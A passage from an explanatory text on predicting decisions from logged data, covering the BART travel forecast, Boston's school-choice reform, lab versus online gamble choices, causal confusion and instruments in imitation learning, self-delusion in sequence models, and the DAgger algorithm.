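A treatment might also be rare because the hospital has few beds or machines for it. The weighted estimate then describes what happens to a patient who gets a bed. A policy that gives everyone a bed could look excellent when evaluated on the log but be impossible to carry out, because the log doesn't record how many beds were free, only who got one.

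Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, call evaluating learned sepsis policies a severe challenge. They try to improve evaluation partly by inferring what counts as a good result from causes of death and indicators in existing treatment guidelines. A better measure of success may help, but it doesn't add data on treatments that doctors didn't try.

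Researchers have more evidence from actual use about systems that warn doctors of sepsis but leave the treatment to them. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that one widely used system, the Epic Sepsis Model, missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Some other systems have led doctors to treat more patients, and mortality was lower after a hospital introduced one of them, but other changes at the same time could explain the difference. A randomised trial could rule out that explanation, and it could avoid the ethical problem with asthma by including only patients for whom doctors consider both treatments reasonable.

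## Predictions tested on new options and new settings

A forecast of what people will choose once a new option opens is easier to check than a claim about how a past patient would have fared under a different treatment, because anyone can later count the choices. In the early 1970s, commuters around San Francisco could drive alone, share a car or take a bus, and the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was about to add trains. Records of past journeys contained no BART trips, so a model that simply repeated past choices would have predicted no BART passengers.

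In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes how his team modelled individual travellers and treated each way of travelling as a set of attributes, such as cost, walking time and waiting time. If a forecaster can estimate from recorded choices how much people mind each attribute, they can add up these estimates for a train that doesn't run yet.

Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel*, gives the details. The model used the standard choice formula, fitted to the journeys of 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. For public transport, part of the utility was

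$$-0.0284\,\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{wage}} - 0.0259\,(\text{riding}) - 0.0689\,(\text{walking}) - 0.0538\,(\text{changing}) - 0.0318\,(\text{interval})$$

The last four terms are the round-trip minutes spent riding, walking and waiting to transfer, and the minutes between services in both directions. Cost is in cents, and the wage is in cents per minute after tax. Dividing 0.0689 by 0.0284 gives 2.43, so workers minded a minute of walking about as much as losing 2.43 minutes' pay. Suppose BART saves a worker 20 minutes of riding compared with the bus but adds 10 minutes of walking. BART's utility relative to the bus is then $0.518 - 0.689 = -0.171$, and the worker is $e^{-0.171}$, or 0.84, times as likely to take BART as the bus.

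The data didn't include some features of BART, such as comfort and fear of crime, so these could not be calculated in this way. Train assumed that, apart from the measured times and costs, reaching BART on foot or by bus was like reaching a bus on foot, and that reaching BART by car was like reaching a bus by car.

The researchers also supplied the choice sets, so the model didn't have to learn these limits from the log. They removed driving alone for anyone whose household had no car. They removed a public transport option if it needed more than three changes or more than four hours of weighted travel time in either direction, or if it was excessive in some other way.

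### What the BART forecast got right

Train then applied the model to workers surveyed after BART opened.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Shared car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
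| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

In total, the model predicted that 12.3% of these workers would use BART, and 6.8% did.

That is much less accurate than the project's best-known result. McFadden reports that his team forecast BART would carry 6.3% of work trips and it carried 6.2%, while the official forecast was about 15%. He says his team was, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because they overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. But these errors don't cancel in Train's figures, where the model overestimated the share of trips using BART on foot by 6.9 percentage points and underestimated the shares reaching it by car and bus by only 1.4 points combined.

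The explanation seems to be that McFadden's comparison leaves out the option of walking to BART. Train repeated the calculation without that option and without the four people in the sample who had chosen it. When Train's categories are combined into driving alone, shared cars, buses and BART, the four predicted and four actual shares all match McFadden's after rounding. McFadden's article doesn't mention an exclusion.

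Removing the option is a reasonable way to find out how well the model handled everything else, and it handled the rest of BART very well. But a planner in 1972 wouldn't have known which option to remove. The full prediction of 12.3% is closer to the official 15% than to what happened, although the official figure was for all work trips and Train's was for a sample. (BART's own early forecast of 258,500 riders in 1975 was nearly double the actual 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine (2016).)

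The sample was also small. If four people were 0.63% of it, it had about 635 workers, about 43 of whom used BART. Chance alone could easily move the actual share by a percentage point, so agreement to within 0.1 points was partly luck, as McFadden has said.

### Why so few people walked to the station

Train considered three explanations for the errors. The first is a known weakness of the choice formula, which assumes that a new option takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus, and a rail line opens that is just like the bus. The formula gives each option a one-third chance, so the chance that the commuter uses public transport rises from 50% to 67%, although the commuter has no new reason to stop driving. Adding three versions of BART could inflate the forecast in the same way.

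To test this, Train fitted two models in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then pick a form of public transport. These models overestimated the use of public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the original model. The weakness therefore probably explains some of the error but not most of it.

Bad data is another possible explanation. The researchers had based their description of the 1975 network on a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus routes. They deleted the extra routes but didn't lengthen the walks to the remaining stops, so the average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the pre-BART data as in the post-BART data, though the bus service had hardly changed. This would explain why the model predicted too many bus passengers. It doesn't explain the error about walking to BART, because planners knew where the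 stations would be.

The remaining explanation is that BART reached on foot had some feature that no earlier option had. When Train refitted the model to choices made after the opening, the term for this option's unmeasured attributes was significantly lower than the term for a bus reached on foot. Train had suspected that walking through the car parks around many stations was unpleasant, but found no significant difference in how people valued a minute's walk to BART and to a bus. With so few BART users, the tests could have missed a difference. The low term could also reflect a dislike, a lack of familiarity or a practical obstacle that the data omitted, and these would call for different remedies.

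### New menus of schools in Boston

In Boston, forecasters committed to their predictions in advance, so they couldn't remove an awkward option later. Until 2013, the city had three zones for elementary schools. A family could apply to any school in its zone or within a mile of home, and to a few citywide schools. From 2014, the city gave each address its own menu of schools within a mile and the nearest schools in several quality tiers. A typical applicant to K1, a grade before school becomes compulsory, kept nine schools, lost sixteen and gained two or three. The changes for K2, the main entry grade, were similar.

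Pathak and Shi published their plan and forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* in January 2014, before families' choices under the new menus were available. They compared the forecasts with the results in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017). They point out that publishing forecasts in advance stops researchers from trying several models and reporting only the one that fit. They had also specified a more flexible model in advance, but it took too long to compute, and its forecasts came late, in 2015.

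Boston's records are unusually good evidence of preferences because each family ranks the schools on its menu and can't gain by ranking a popular school lower than it really wants to. The log includes each family's first ten choices. A child first applies to the family's top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. The process repeats with each round of rejections. Children already at a school have the highest priority, followed by those with a sibling there, and a lottery number breaks ties.

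The main model estimated each school's general attractiveness and the effects of distance, siblings, language programmes and other recorded characteristics. Unlike BART, the schools weren't new to the model, because a school added to one family's menu would generally have had applications from families elsewhere in the city.

To forecast the results of the reform, Pathak and Shi:

1. predicted how many children would apply from each neighbourhood, and drew their characteristics from past applicants
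2. used the model to rank the schools on each child's new menu, and kept the top ten
3. drew lottery numbers and ran the city's assignment procedure
4. repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results

They forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods: access to quality, the average distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place. Access to quality was the average chance that a child would get into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranked all such schools first.

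The comparison was a simple rule that needed no fitting. It assumes that children already in a programme want to stay in it or, failing that, in the same school. After that, it assumes families prefer a sibling's school, a suitable language programme if the child is learning English, a better tier, and a shorter walk, in that order. Many people in Boston expected families to choose by tier and then distance.

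### A good choice model with the wrong applicants

Each figure in the table is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the 14 neighbourhoods, so an error of 13 points in access corresponds to about 3.5 points in a typical neighbourhood. "Refitted" means that Pathak and Shi re-estimated the choice model from the choices families made after the reform.

| Outcome | Rule, forecast applicants | Model, forecast applicants | Rule, actual applicants | Model, actual applicants | Refitted model, actual applicants |
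|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 access (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| K1 distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| K1 without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| K2 access (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| K2 distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| K2 without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

In the forecasts filed in advance, the choice model clearly beat the simple rule for K1. For K2, it predicted distance slightly better but the other two outcomes worse. The flexible model, which let families differ in how much they cared about distance and school performance, did about as well as the main one.

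The K2 result depended a lot on who applied. More children than expected continued from K1, partly because Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the city changes programme codes between grades. Fewer new children applied, although numbers had been rising. With the actual applicants, the choice model had the smaller error on every outcome for both grades, though the difference was slight for the number of children without a place.

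The simple rule's error in K2 access rose from 13 to 22 points when Pathak and Shi replaced the forecast applicants with the real ones, because its mistakes about choices had been offsetting the mistakes in the applicant forecast. A comparison based only on the original K2 access forecast would therefore have favored the simple rule, even though it described how families choose less accurately than the other method.

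The model's 95% ranges were also too narrow. For the number of K2 children without a place, they contained the true number in only 2 of 14 neighbourhoods, and in only 5 even when the model used the actual applicants. These "true" numbers are partly calculated. Pathak and Shi ran the city's procedure on the families' real rankings but with the previous year's number of places, because they didn't try to forecast the places that officials would add or remove.

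The simple rule and the model were almost equally accurate at predicting individual children's first choices. For K1, the rule was wrong for 59% of children and the model for 54%. For K2, the figures were 33% and 32%. The model did better at predicting the share of a neighbourhood's first choices that went to each school. For K1, about 41% of the rule's predicted first choices would have had to move to another school to match the real shares, compared with 20% of the model's. The model's predictions can therefore be useful to a city that needs to know how many children want each school, even when they are wrong for most families.

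### Stable preferences when the menu is known

Refitting the model to the new choices hardly improved its forecasts and in some cases made them slightly worse, which is possible because fitting a model to individual rankings doesn't guarantee a better forecast of access. If the reform had changed what families wanted, refitting should have clearly improved the forecasts. Pathak and Shi conclude that preferences were stable enough for a model fitted under the old menus to work under the new ones. Lucas doubted that the large economic models of his day had this kind of stability.

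The new website displayed each school's tier, which the old brochures didn't, and this could have changed preferences. But the share of K1 families who ranked a top-tier school first was no higher than the model predicted, and the share of K2 families was only a few percentage points higher. The simple rule predicted that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35% did.

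Some of the remaining error came from assuming that every family ranks ten schools. When Pathak and Shi gave the refitted model the real length of each family's list, the error in access fell from 7 to 3 points for K1 and from 13 to 7 for K2. The distance forecasts became slightly worse.

Pathak and Shi say that Boston might have chosen a different plan with a better forecast of who would apply. They compared eight possible plans, two at a time, on each outcome in each neighbourhood. Since Boston adopted only one plan, they used the refitted model with the actual applicants as the standard. The model fitted to old choices ranked the two plans differently from this standard in 5% of comparisons when given the actual applicants, and in 16% when given the forecast ones. The simple rule did so in nearly a third. These figures somewhat overstate the model's advantage over the rule, because the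 standard is a version of the same model.

All of this depends on knowing which schools each family could rank. The city published the formula, so the researchers could list those schools exactly, before and after the reform, and didn't have to work out whether a school was unavailable to a family or just unpopular.

A model given only the old rankings, with no list of who could apply where, could not have accounted for the reform's removal of some schools from families' options. Of the first choices families made in 2013, 16% for K1 and 21% for K2 were schools that the same families couldn't have ranked under the new plan. If the model repeated the old choices, it would still predict those schools.

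The opposite mistake, treating every school outside a family's old menu as still unavailable to them, would have been harder to notice, because only 7% of K1 first choices and 5% of K2 first choices in 2014 were schools missing from the family's old menu. As with the rare bridge crossings, a model could get all of these choices wrong and lose little accuracy.

One constraint changed without the model being given the new rule. Boston replaced the test that decides which children can enter programmes for English learners, and fewer children qualified, so the forecast for K2 counted too many children as eligible. Nobody could have predicted this from the old log, because a separate office made the decision independently of families' earlier choices. The researchers could easily have given the model the new test's pass rate if they had known about it.

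### Gambles in the laboratory and online

In experiments with gambles, researchers know which options each person had. The person sees two gambles on a screen, usually with the possible payments and their probabilities, and can always choose either one. If a model trained on one such experiment fails on another, hidden constraints on the options can't be the reason.

Two sets of records allow this test. The smaller, CPC15, covers 150 pairs of gambles and 446 people, who made their choices in laboratories at two Israeli universities. The larger, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 pairs and 14,711 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The models predict what share of people will pick each gamble.

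The laboratory record was small, so a neural network meant to predict the laboratory choices was trained first on choices simulated by a psychological theory and then on the real ones. Its typical error was about 7 percentage points on laboratory problems held back from training and about 17 points on the online problems. The online record was far larger, but networks trained on it predicted the laboratory choices less well than a simpler method, an average of many decision trees, trained on the same data. Every method did much better on the kind of record it was trained on.

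The difference was largest where one gamble was plainly better, meaning that it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. For example, a 60% chance of \$10 is plainly better than a 50% chance of \$10. In pairs like this, the share choosing the better gamble was mostly between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and mostly between 62% and 97% online.

One explanation is that people chose more carelessly online. A simple way to represent this is to assume that a fraction $g$ of people guess and that the rest make noisier versions of the laboratory choices. If $p$ is the laboratory network's prediction, the adjusted prediction is

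$$\frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,\sigma\!\left(f \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the logarithm of the odds back into a probability, and a value of $f$ below one moves predictions towards 50%. The values that best fit the online data are $g = 0.28$ and $f = 0.62$. If 95% of people in the laboratory would choose a gamble, the adjusted prediction for people online is about 76%.

Adding these two numbers reduced the laboratory network's typical error on the online choices from about 16 to 12 points. It also closed more than half of the gap in squared error between that network and one trained on online choices. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two numbers were fitted to those same choices. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as pay and how often people saw the results of their choices.

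If carelessness is the reason, a network can predict the online choices very accurately by learning how often people there weren't paying attention. An analyst who applied the standard choice formula would wrongly infer weaker preferences from those choices. At 95%, the formula gives a utility gap between the two gambles of $\ln 19 = 2.94$. At 76%, it gives only about 1.17, although by assumption the people who weren't guessing had the same preferences in both settings.

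## Causal methods for learning from people who knew more than the record shows

People who choose between gambles on a screen know only what the researchers show them, but drivers and doctors usually know things that the log omits. A model may misjudge the reasons for their decisions because they acted on this missing information, such as a radio report of ice. Even when nothing is missing, the model may mistake a recorded effect of a decision for a reason behind it.

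### When a symptom looks like a reason

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from camera images. The images show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict braking from the light, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on. If the dashboard is covered, the model has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

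Ordinary tests don't reveal this fault. Suppose a driver brakes once in every 100 frames of video, for ten frames. The rule "do whatever you did in the last frame" is wrong only when braking starts and stops, so it is right 98% of the time. But a car that follows this rule and sets off without braking will never brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested how seeing the previous action affects networks that learn from demonstrations, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, which came from trained programs. One network in each pair could also see the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted the programs' actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks acted for themselves, those that saw the previous action needed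 many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the program's actions more accurately but played worse.

They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A model that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

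Statistical tests on the log may not identify the true causes. A standard test checks whether a feature helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. In one of the control tasks, the current state follows exactly from the previous state and action, so no feature adds much. The misleading feature added 0.027 bits, more than either of the two real causes, which added 0.013 and 0.019.

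De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions. With $n$ features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, which is over a billion for 30 features. They trained one network to act using any of these sets, by hiding a random selection of features at each training step. Then they searched for the right set in one of two ways:

- **Trial runs.** The network plays an episode using one set of features, and the researchers record the total reward. They fit a score for each feature to the results, so they don't have to try every set.
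- **Expert queries.** The researchers find situations where different sets lead to different actions, and ask the expert what to do there.

On the two control tasks, trial runs identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Querying an expert also identified them, and outperformed the DAgger algorithm with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on one task and tens of thousands on the other. In the Atari games, trial runs helped but querying an expert didn't, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

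The method needs features that separate causes from symptoms. When the researchers mixed the features together on one task, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The method also needs either a safe way to run policies that may be bad or an expert who can answer questions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both expert queries and rewards by changing the state in which each run starts, which is often easy with a machine. The paper tests this on two simple control systems.

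### Later work on copying past actions

If the analyst already knows which feature is misleading, no intervention may be necessary. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading feature is the previous action, which a model can often infer from a series of past images. Its training method uses only the log, but this assumption comes from the researchers.

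Newer models can have the opposite problem, with too weak a link between past and future actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well each action predicts the next. In older models that output a single best action, the link was stronger than in the expert's behaviour, which suggests that the models copy their past actions. In diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, it was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker. Training these policies to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their average success rate when they used long histories.

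But *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that this remedy works only on some tasks. The researchers argue that the underlying problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In one simulated task, a robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained the robot's model to report this number, which should have been ideal help. The model became more accurate on new expert runs, but on its own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 55.5% to 19.0%. The expert runs hadn't taught it to count presses correctly after its own mistakes.

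In their solution, a separate vision-language model picks out a few key moments from the past, such as each button press, and the policy receives only those. A robot that fumbles before pressing a button therefore has nearly the same recorded history as an expert who presses it without fumbling. The method raised success rates on real robots by up to 70% over the best alternative. It works because people specify which events matter for each task.

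*WorldToken* (2026) also suggests that longer histories may help a policy imitate the expert but make it more sensitive to differences between the demonstrations and its own behaviour. Policies trained on ten steps of history succeeded 28% of the time when they could see only the latest step, compared with 47% for policies trained on one step. Some reliance on history is probably useful, such as for tracking motion.

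The problem persists in large pretrained models. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots built on pretrained vision-language models and meant to follow written instructions. Some of these robots ignore the instruction and respond to an irrelevant visual cue that happened to accompany a task in training. How often this happened varied substantially between pretrained models, even with the same robot data. The explanation a model learns from a log therefore depends partly on its earlier training.

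### When the person knew something the log omits

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* that the model in de Haan and colleagues' experiments had access to everything that influenced the expert. If the log lacks one of the expert's reasons, searching the recorded features can't find it.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, work out when an imitator can match the expert's average result without seeing everything the expert saw. Their example uses drone recordings of a motorway. The drone records the positions and speeds of the cars, $Z$, but not the tail light of the car in front, $L$. The driver sees both and chooses an action, $X$, which leads to an outcome, $Y$, that the drone also doesn't record.

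The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The analyst deletes the arrows that leave $X$, which represent what the action does. Any link that remains between $X$ and $Y$ comes from something that influenced the human's choice and is also related to the outcome. Imitation works if the analyst can block every such link using information that the imitator has. In symbols, the imitator needs a set of inputs $Z$ for which

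$$(Y \perp X \mid Z)_{G_{\underline{X}}}$$

Here $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram without the arrows leaving $X$, and the condition is that $X$ and $Y$ are independent in that diagram given $Z$. If such a set exists, the imitator should copy how often the expert took each action for each value of $Z$. If none exists, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert on the basis of the diagram alone.

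The motorway diagram fails if the tail light $L$ affects both the action $X$ and the outcome $Y$, because the path $X \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ stays open. Suppose $Z$ and $L$ each have two values and all four combinations are equally common. The right action is 1 when $Z$ and $L$ match and 0 when they differ, and the driver always chooses it. For each value of $Z$, the log contains both actions equally often. A perfect clone therefore picks at random and succeeds half the time, and no other rule based on $Z$ alone does better.

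The diagram passes if the tail light influences the driver but does not directly affect the outcome. The remaining paths, $X \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$ and $X \leftarrow L \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, both go through $Z$, which the imitator observes. If drivers brake on 30% of occasions at a certain distance, an imitator that brakes on a random 30% will do as well on average, because braking at different moments from the driver is, by assumption, no worse.

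Giving a model more inputs can make it worse at imitating the expert. In another version of the driving example, the log also contains the braking of a car to the left, which depends on the tail light and on the weather. The weather affects the outcome, but the driver doesn't react to it. A model that uses the left-hand car as a clue to the tail light will react to the weather too. In a simulation based on the drone data, the distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.0018 for the imitator that ignored the left-hand car and by 0.29 for the one that used it.

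When the diagram fails the test, the numbers in the log sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the log includes the outcome and an intermediate step between action and outcome. The analyst can calculate from this log that always taking one particular action succeeds 82% of the time, the same as the expert. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) considers the further knowledge that some causes matter only in certain circumstances.

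People usually make several decisions in a row, and each one changes what they see later. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to this case, giving a necessary and sufficient condition on the diagram and an efficient algorithm for checking it.

The haulier's log fails the basic test because ice affects both the drivers' choices and the outcome of the crossing. The most direct remedy is to start recording the radio reports. Zhang and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning matches the expert if the imitator sees everything the expert used and no other hidden factor affects the action.

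### Past states as instruments

Sometimes a hidden factor that the expert doesn't take into account distorts the recorded actions. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in a persistent wind. The log contains the drone's actual heading, not the one the pilot intended. A gust from the left pushes the drone to the right and, if it lasts, also tilts the next recorded heading to the right. In the log, the pilot therefore appears to correct less than they do, or even to steer further off course.

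Suppose each gust lasts two seconds and the pilot tries to undo half of any displacement every second. With $s_t$ for the drone's sideways position and $u_t$ for the new gust, the recorded movement is

$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}$$

and the next position is $s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$. The previous gust, $u_{t-1}$, affects both the current position and the recorded movement. If gusts are independent with variance 1, fitting movements to positions gives a correction of $-1/4$ instead of $-1/2$. A clone that corrects this weakly would, in the same wind, have twice the pilot's average squared distance from the line.

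An instrument can fix this. It is a source of variation in one variable that is independent of the hidden factor, as the assignment of judges was in the New York bail studies. Here the instrument is the drone's previous position, $s_{t-1}$. It meets three conditions: it is independent of the gust that causes the problem, it affects the current movement only through the current position, and it helps to predict that position. The corrected estimate is

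$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s_{t-1}, a_t)}{\text{Cov}(s_{t-1}, s_t)} = \frac{-1.5}{3} = -0.5$$

which is the pilot's true rule.

Swamy and colleagues developed two methods for more complicated policies. One uses a simulator to generate new current positions from each past position, which removes the effect of the recorded gust, and then fits the recorded actions to the new positions. The other uses only the log. It trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the past state, while training the policy to make those errors unpredictable. Both methods did better than cloning on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, where the researchers had added the noise themselves.

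The longer a gust lasts, the further back the analyst has to look for a valid instrument, and the less well that older state predicts the current one. The analyst also has to know roughly how long the disturbance lasts. These methods recover what the expert would do given the recorded state, so they don't supply information that only the expert had. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proposes a framework for logs that omit both factors the expert knew about and factors the expert didn't, which would suit a haulier whose drivers hear about ice but can't foresee gusts.

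The calculation also assumes that the noise is added to the action. Swamy and colleagues note that without this assumption, an instrument gives only upper and lower limits. Suppose the council waives the bridge toll in randomly chosen weeks, and the haulier wants to know how many lorries would arrive on time if they all crossed.

| | Lorries that cross | Cross and arrive on time | On-time rate if all crossed |
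|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a toll | 40% | 36% | 36–96% |
| Weeks without a toll | 80% | 68% | 68–88% |

As in the comparison of lenient and strict judges, each range covers every possible result for the lorries that didn't cross. If the waiver affects punctuality only by changing which road drivers take, both ranges apply, so the answer is between 68% and 88%. Longer queues in the free weeks could make that assumption false.

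### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Hidden knowledge causes a further problem when a sequence model acts and then uses its own actions to predict what comes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one, so in a log of the expert's choices, a prize follows every opening.

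A model trained on this log predicts the expert's results perfectly. But if the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. It treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. A model trained on the haulier's log could make the same error by choosing the bridge and then inferring from that choice that there is no ice.

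The error can persist even when the model sees the results. In another of their examples, a machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knows which is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 at random. The table shows the probability it should then give to lever 3 being the best, depending on whether it counts its own pull as evidence.

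| | Counts its own pull as evidence | Doesn't count it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After no payout | 33% | 8% |
| After a payout | 82% | 43% |

In the left column, even a failure makes lever 3 look better than before. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each method. In one run with the error, the model pulled lever 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although lever 3 wasn't the best and the run had only five payouts. The model settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs with the error, but ended up mostly pulling the best one in all three runs without it.

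The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. The results of these actions count as evidence, but the choice of action is not evidence of what an expert knew. In the box example, this gives the correct prediction of 50%, but it requires a causal model that includes the hidden factor. Alternatively, an expert who knows the hidden factor can say during training what they would do after each of the model's actions.

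A fixed log can't provide those answers. If the model pulls lever 3 where the expert pulled lever 1, the rest of that record no longer applies. Another record that starts with lever 3 may come from a machine with a different best lever. Ortega and colleagues say the problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence, and that avoiding it requires assumptions about the hidden factor. They expect little harm where observations quickly reveal what the expert knew, such as when the driver can see the ice before turning onto the bridge.

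### Learning to experiment from a log

Models can nevertheless learn from a log how to find missing information by experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a model by behavioural cloning on records of an expert's experiments. Each record involved five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to maximise one particular variable.

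In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the model on systems where D had the strongest influence on E. When allowed to run its own experiments first, the model achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than simple rules such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The model had therefore learned a procedure that worked for a causal link absent from the training records. The procedure no longer worked when the model could only observe the variables and not change them.

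A second test had ten variables and a cue that showed which five mattered. The model learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

These results are compatible with those of Ortega and colleagues because the demonstrator began each record with no information the model lacked, and everything it learned afterwards appeared in the log. The haulier's drivers, by contrast, hear about the ice before setting out and don't test the bridge, so their log contains no experiments to imitate.

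Explanations in the log can help when experiments don't settle the question. In one task, the correct object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the log didn't show which property mattered. Models that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object had all three distinguishing properties. Written reasons for decisions, such as "bridge icy, took the ring road", might help similarly if firms recorded them.

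Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. They gave it four examples of experiments in which the relevant property was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It could then work out when a third property was the relevant one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. All these tests used small, tidy problems with few possible experiments, which are much simpler than finding out why a city's drivers avoid a bridge.

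### What each method needs besides the log

| Method | Needed from outside the log |
|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues | An intervention: trial runs with a score, or answers from an expert |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | An intervention: control over the starting state |
| *Fighting Copycat Agents* | Part of a causal diagram: knowledge that the previous action is misleading |
| Zhang and colleagues; Kumor and colleagues | A causal diagram |
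| Swamy and colleagues | An instrument, and knowledge of how long the noise lasts |
| Ortega and colleagues | A causal model of what the expert knew, or an expert who answers during training |
| Lampinen and colleagues | An intervention when the model is in use, after training on records of experiments |

An analyst can use the log to rule out some diagrams and instruments, but not to confirm that one is right. If the analyst doesn't know about the radio reports and leaves ice out of the diagram, the haulier's log passes the test of Zhang and colleagues, and the cloned policy sends lorries onto an icy bridge. An intervention is easier to check, because the firm would see what happened to the first lorry.

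## Learning from consequences in driving and computer use

The haulier can get evidence that its log lacks by sending one lorry over the bridge. Developers of self-driving cars and of software that operates computers collect such evidence on a larger scale. They can ask an expert about the situations a model's own actions lead to, let the model practise in a simulator, or let it attempt the real task and check the result.

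### Asking the expert about the model's own mistakes

The DAgger algorithm, short for "dataset aggregation", takes the first approach. Ross and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy does the task, and the expert says at each step what they would have done.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
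4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the policy that performs best in a final check.

In early rounds, the expert can also control some of the steps, so that those rounds don't consist entirely of situations that only a poor policy would reach.

Cloning from a fixed log can lead to errors that grow with the square of the trip's length. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies satisfies

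$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

As before, $T$ is the number of steps and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert then takes over. The new term, $\epsilon_N$, is the error rate of whichever single policy best matches the expert's answers over all the rounds. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the trip. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and $u = 3$, the extra cost is at most 3 plus that constant, while the bound for plain cloning allows 100. (The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round.)

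In a kart-racing game, plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. The DAgger policies got stuck too, but they received the expert's advice in that position and learned to get out.

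For the haulier, this would mean asking an experienced driver what to do once a lorry has turned towards the low tunnel. The answers would show how drivers recover, and perhaps which turns they think are impossible. But if every driver wrongly believes the council has closed the bridge, every answer will repeat the mistake, and the bound won't account for it because it only compares the model with the expert.

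### What simulators and real trials add

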